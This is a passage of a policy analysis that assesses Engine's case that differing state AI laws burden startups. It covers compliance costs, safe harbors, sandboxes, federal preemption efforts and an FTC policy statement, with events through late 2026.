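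Engine prefers safe harbors, like those in an Ohio cybersecurity law and the federal program for children's online privacy. For AI, it points to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and has asked for a shorter version that startups could use. A safe harbor tells a startup what it must do to get legal protection, which helps a company that can't afford much legal advice. But the startup still has to pay to meet the standard, and a safe harbor does little to protect people from companies that opt out unless an enforceable rule backs it. Utah's law on mental health chatbots has such a rule, and it gives companies that test their products, manage risks and oversee the chatbots a defense against charges of practicing therapy without a license.

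Regulatory sandboxes relax the rules during a trial, which is useful when nobody yet knows what a sensible rule would be. Texas included one in the AI law it passed in 2025. Jung and Lindfors acknowledge that sandboxes need staff and money from the regulator, that many startups will stay out because of investor pressure or because their product doesn't fit, and that those that take part face the ordinary rules when they leave. A sandbox can postpone a startup's compliance costs and help a regulator write better rules, but it won't make audits cheaper.

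## Do differing state laws add to the burden, and should federal law replace them?

How much differing state laws cost a startup depends on whether each state requires new work or one set of documents satisfies them all. Engine can point to laws on AI therapy and chatbots that now differ in expensive ways, but it hasn't shown how much such differences cost a typical startup. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, and the leading bill would leave in place most of the state laws that startups face.

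### Engine's position and who shared it

In its March 2025 agenda, Engine welcomed state and city efforts to attract AI investment and support research, but said that states and cities must not write their own AI rules. It called for federal preemption "if necessary", leaving open the possibility that states would hold back voluntarily. States didn't hold back, and a year later *Digesting Trump's AI wishlist for Congress*, also by Engine, called strong federal preemption the "straightforward solution".

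In its own request for preemption, OpenAI warned of state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). Some state officials agreed. Connecticut's chief innovation officer, whose testimony Engine quoted, told legislators in 2025 that uniform rules were preferable to a "state-by-state approach" and that a broad AI bill could drive companies elsewhere.

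### How many laws are there?

Engine often measures the patchwork by the number of bills states introduce. Bloomberg Government counted more than 781 pending in March 2025, and Engine put the number above 1,000 by May. For 2026, Engine reported over 1,600 proposals in March and later, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Narrower definitions give much lower totals. The National Conference of State Legislatures found 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals.

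Most bills fail, so enacted laws are a better measure. Scott Brennen's center at New York University counted 159 AI laws enacted in 2025, not including laws on data centers, or at most about one for every six bills (*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). States had enacted another 109 by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier.

Many of these laws don't apply to a typical startup. The safety laws in California, New York and now Illinois cover developers of the largest models. Virginia and Tennessee each passed a law in 2026 that orders a study. Montana's 2025 law protects a "right to compute" and limits what the state can restrict.

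The laws most likely to apply to a startup concern chatbots, automated decisions about people, and AI-generated images and audio. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, by Brennen's count. Engine says some chatbot laws are broad enough to cover tutors, translators and customer service tools. California also requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data. Neither Engine nor Brennen says how many laws apply to an average startup, and the number varies widely by product. A company that sells software for reading invoices probably faces very few, while one that makes a companion app for teenagers has to check nearly every chatbot law.

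### When do differences cost money?

A simple formula separates the cost of having rules from the cost of having different ones. Let F be the cost of complying with the first state's rule, n the number of states whose rules apply, and s the share of the work that a startup can reuse in each additional state:

total cost = F + (n − 1)(1 − s)F

Suppose a startup has customers in 12 states with AI laws, and complying with the first state's law costs $10,000. The total is $21,000 if the startup can reuse 90% of that work in each of the other 11 states, and $109,000 if it can reuse only 10%. On the average seed-stage budget of $55,000 a month, the lower total equals less than two weeks of operating money and the higher one about two months.

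The state laws on the largest models are similar, so complying with more than one adds relatively little cost. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53, and Illinois used the same template but added outside audits from 2028. Companies can also reuse their work on many chatbot requirements. Brennen finds that most of the 2026 chatbot laws build on those that California and New York passed in 2025, which require companies to tell users they aren't talking to a human and to deal with risks such as self-harm. A startup can write that notice once and show it everywhere. Age checks are harder to standardize because Republican-backed bills tend to have stricter requirements for verifying ages and involving parents. Penalties also vary. Oregon lets individuals sue over chatbot violations, so a mistake there could cost far more than the same mistake in a state where only the attorney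 general can act.

AI therapy is close to the expensive end of the range. Utah permits mental health chatbots and gives careful companies a legal defense. Nevada and Illinois generally prohibit AI from providing therapy but allow it for tasks such as scheduling, and Maine enacted a ban in 2026. Complying with Utah's law doesn't let a startup offer its product in Nevada. The startup's main loss is the customers it can't serve, which the formula leaves out.

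Laws on automated decisions fall somewhere between. The law firm Goodwin (2026) lists duties that many of them share, such as notifying people and letting them ask for human review, but says the laws differ on which software they cover. Colorado's new law covers software that is more than a minor factor in a decision, while California's rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A tool that scores job applicants for a recruiter who makes the final choice might therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's. The startup could reuse its notice, but it would need legal advice to find out which states required one.

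A state can pass a different AI law without adding much to compliance costs, as Texas did. Legislators modeled the first draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act on Colorado's 2024 AI Act and added a right for individuals to sue. The version that Governor Abbott signed in June 2025 had narrow duties for developers, a regulatory sandbox, and enforcement only by the attorney general. Little of the work required by Colorado's original Act, such as annual impact assessments, would have helped a startup comply in Texas, but Texas required so little that the extra cost would have been small. The formula overstates the cost here because it assigns every state's rule the same cost as the first.

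It can also overstate the cost when a startup follows the strictest rule everywhere instead of keeping a separate version of its product for each state. A single version is often cheaper, although it lets one strict state decide how the product works for customers in all the others. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill on similar grounds, describing a "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set the standard for the country. But a startup still has to pay someone to confirm that two laws really are similar, so s never quite reaches 1.

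Engine wrote in July 2025 that the patchwork of state laws was "saddling" startups with tens of thousands of dollars in duplicate costs. It gave no source, and neither Colorado's AI Act nor California's rules on automated decisions had taken effect yet. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank that wants states to be able to protect children online, concluded in April that state AI laws were not the "dire 'patchwork'" that the administration described. Engine's case was stronger by then than a year earlier, mostly because of chatbot laws. An estimate of how much compliance work startups repeat from state to state would strengthen it further, but Engine doesn't appear to have published one.

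### Why leave the rules to states?

Opponents of preemption argue that AI is changing too fast for anyone to know the right national rule, so state experiments are more valuable than uniformity. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they also say that states have long experience regulating many of the fields where AI is used, such as education and policing.

Colorado's 2024 Act is a good example of what state experiments can achieve. It was the model for bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Texas. Virginia's governor vetoed the bill there, Connecticut and Texas passed much narrower ones, and Colorado replaced its own law before it took effect. States moved away from an expensive approach without a federal law requiring it, though New York's Senate passed a similar bill with independent audits in June 2026. If Congress had adopted the Colorado model in 2024, startups in every state would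 have had to prepare for it, and only Congress could have changed it.

States have also acted because Congress mostly hasn't. Engine's 2026 review names one federal law passed the year before, a narrow law requiring platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. If Congress preempted state laws without writing a standard of its own, people would lose state protections with no federal ones to replace them. In its agenda, Engine partly answers this concern by arguing that existing law already covers many harms. But by March 2026 Engine accepted that preemption would "likely need to be paired with" a balanced federal rulebook.

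In the formula, replacing 12 state rules with one federal rule removes the cost of the differences and leaves the cost of the federal rule. Banning state rules without a replacement removes the whole cost, including the first F. Someone who thinks the rules themselves are bad might want that, but the patchwork argument doesn't justify it.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

Congress's first attempt at preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, was close to an outright ban. House Republicans passed it in 2025 as part of their budget bill. The special procedure for that bill requires each provision to affect the budget, so the moratorium's supporters tied it to states' eligibility for certain federal funds. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then backed out of a compromise she had reached with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. Representative Lori Trahan recalls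 in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

The AI Action Plan, released weeks later, was milder. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Engine called the plan a "welcome shift away from a patchwork of state laws" without mentioning the funding condition. This praise was too generous, because withholding a grant puts pressure on a state's legislature but doesn't free startups from following the state's law.

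State laws were a small part of Engine's October 2025 filing with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Engine's *Startup News Digest 10/31/25* (2025) describes a filing mostly about investment rules, independent contractors, immigration and patents. Engine wanted more people to qualify as startup investors and cheaper ways to challenge weak patents. It also urged the office to work with Congress to prevent a patchwork of state and federal AI rules.

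In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and supporters of preemption tried unsuccessfully to add it to the annual defense bill. In a letter to congressional leaders published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), the signers strongly opposed a "sweeping moratorium" in that bill.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order also gave federal agencies several tasks due by March 11, 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026)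 found that only the Justice Department met the deadline, by setting up the task force in January.

States kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. The order may still have had some effect, since only 29 states had enacted an AI law by July 1, compared with 39 a year before. Brennen could not find a simple pattern by party or by how much broadband money a state stood to lose. He thinks the order may have done more to change the subjects of state laws. It said the federal government should not preempt laws on child safety or data centers, and states passed many laws on both subjects.

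### A federal framework, and an FTC statement Engine opposed

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a light national standard. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the four-page framework "thin on details". Engine liked much of it, including regulatory sandboxes, public data sets and a ban on states penalizing AI developers for other people's crimes. It was less happy about age checks for services that minors are likely to use, and it doubted that Congress would pass preemption after two failed attempts had hardened opposition.

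On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took another approach and asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission reasoned that people expect AI systems to give accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly designs its system to put other goals first. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that a company could avoid deceiving people by disclosing those goals clearly and repeatedly. The commission added that federal regulation overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, even if Congress never expressly said so.

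A startup might adjust its hiring software because a state law requires it to prevent discriminatory results. Under the FTC's theory, that adjustment could be deceptive, but if the startup reverses it, the state can sue. The FTC would say that federal law overrides the state law, but a policy statement doesn't repeal a state law, and the startup wouldn't know whether the FTC was right until a court decided.

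This is why Engine objected even though it also wanted uniform rules. Engine (2026) told the commission that the statement treated state and federal duties as irreconcilable and would put AI startups in an "untenable position". Engine's *Startup News Digest 07/31/26* (2026) adds that the uncertainty is worst for companies without lawyers on staff. Engine was right to object, because the statement would have added a federal duty without removing the state one.

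Groups that disagree with Engine about state laws also opposed the statement. EFF (2026), a digital rights organization, argued that the statement violated the First Amendment and that the FTC can't preempt state laws that Congress has left in place. EPIC also denied that the FTC had this power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that some state laws raise free speech problems but urged it to be restrained about its authority. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed a joint comment with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

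### Where preemption stands in December 2026

The most serious bill came from Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal plan yet for the safety of the most advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so broad.

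They introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. The bill would mainly unify the rules for companies like OpenAI and Google, so a startup with a chatbot or a hiring tool would get almost no relief.

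In November Trahan proposed weakening the preemption further by making federal law a floor, so states could keep any rule that is more protective. Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's midterms, which makes broad preemption less likely from January. But a floor would need Trump's signature, and he has spent a year trying to get rid of strict state laws.

### Did Engine's comment make a difference?

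The AI Action Plan matched Engine's requests on open models, lighter regulation and state laws, but this is weak evidence that Engine influenced it, since much larger groups also requested preemption among the 10,068 responses. Stronger evidence would be a proposal in the plan that only Engine had made, or an official crediting Engine for one of the plan's proposals. The funding condition doesn't qualify as a proposal only Engine had made, because it isn't in Engine's March agenda.

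Engine could have helped less visibly, because a request for relief from state laws is easier to defend when it comes from startups as well as from Google. Governor Youngkin, for example, cited small companies to justify his veto in Virginia. But the administration was already inclined to agree with Engine about regulation. It was not so inclined on skilled immigration. Engine had asked for more H-1B visas, and within months of publishing the plan, the administration introduced a $100,000 fee for them.
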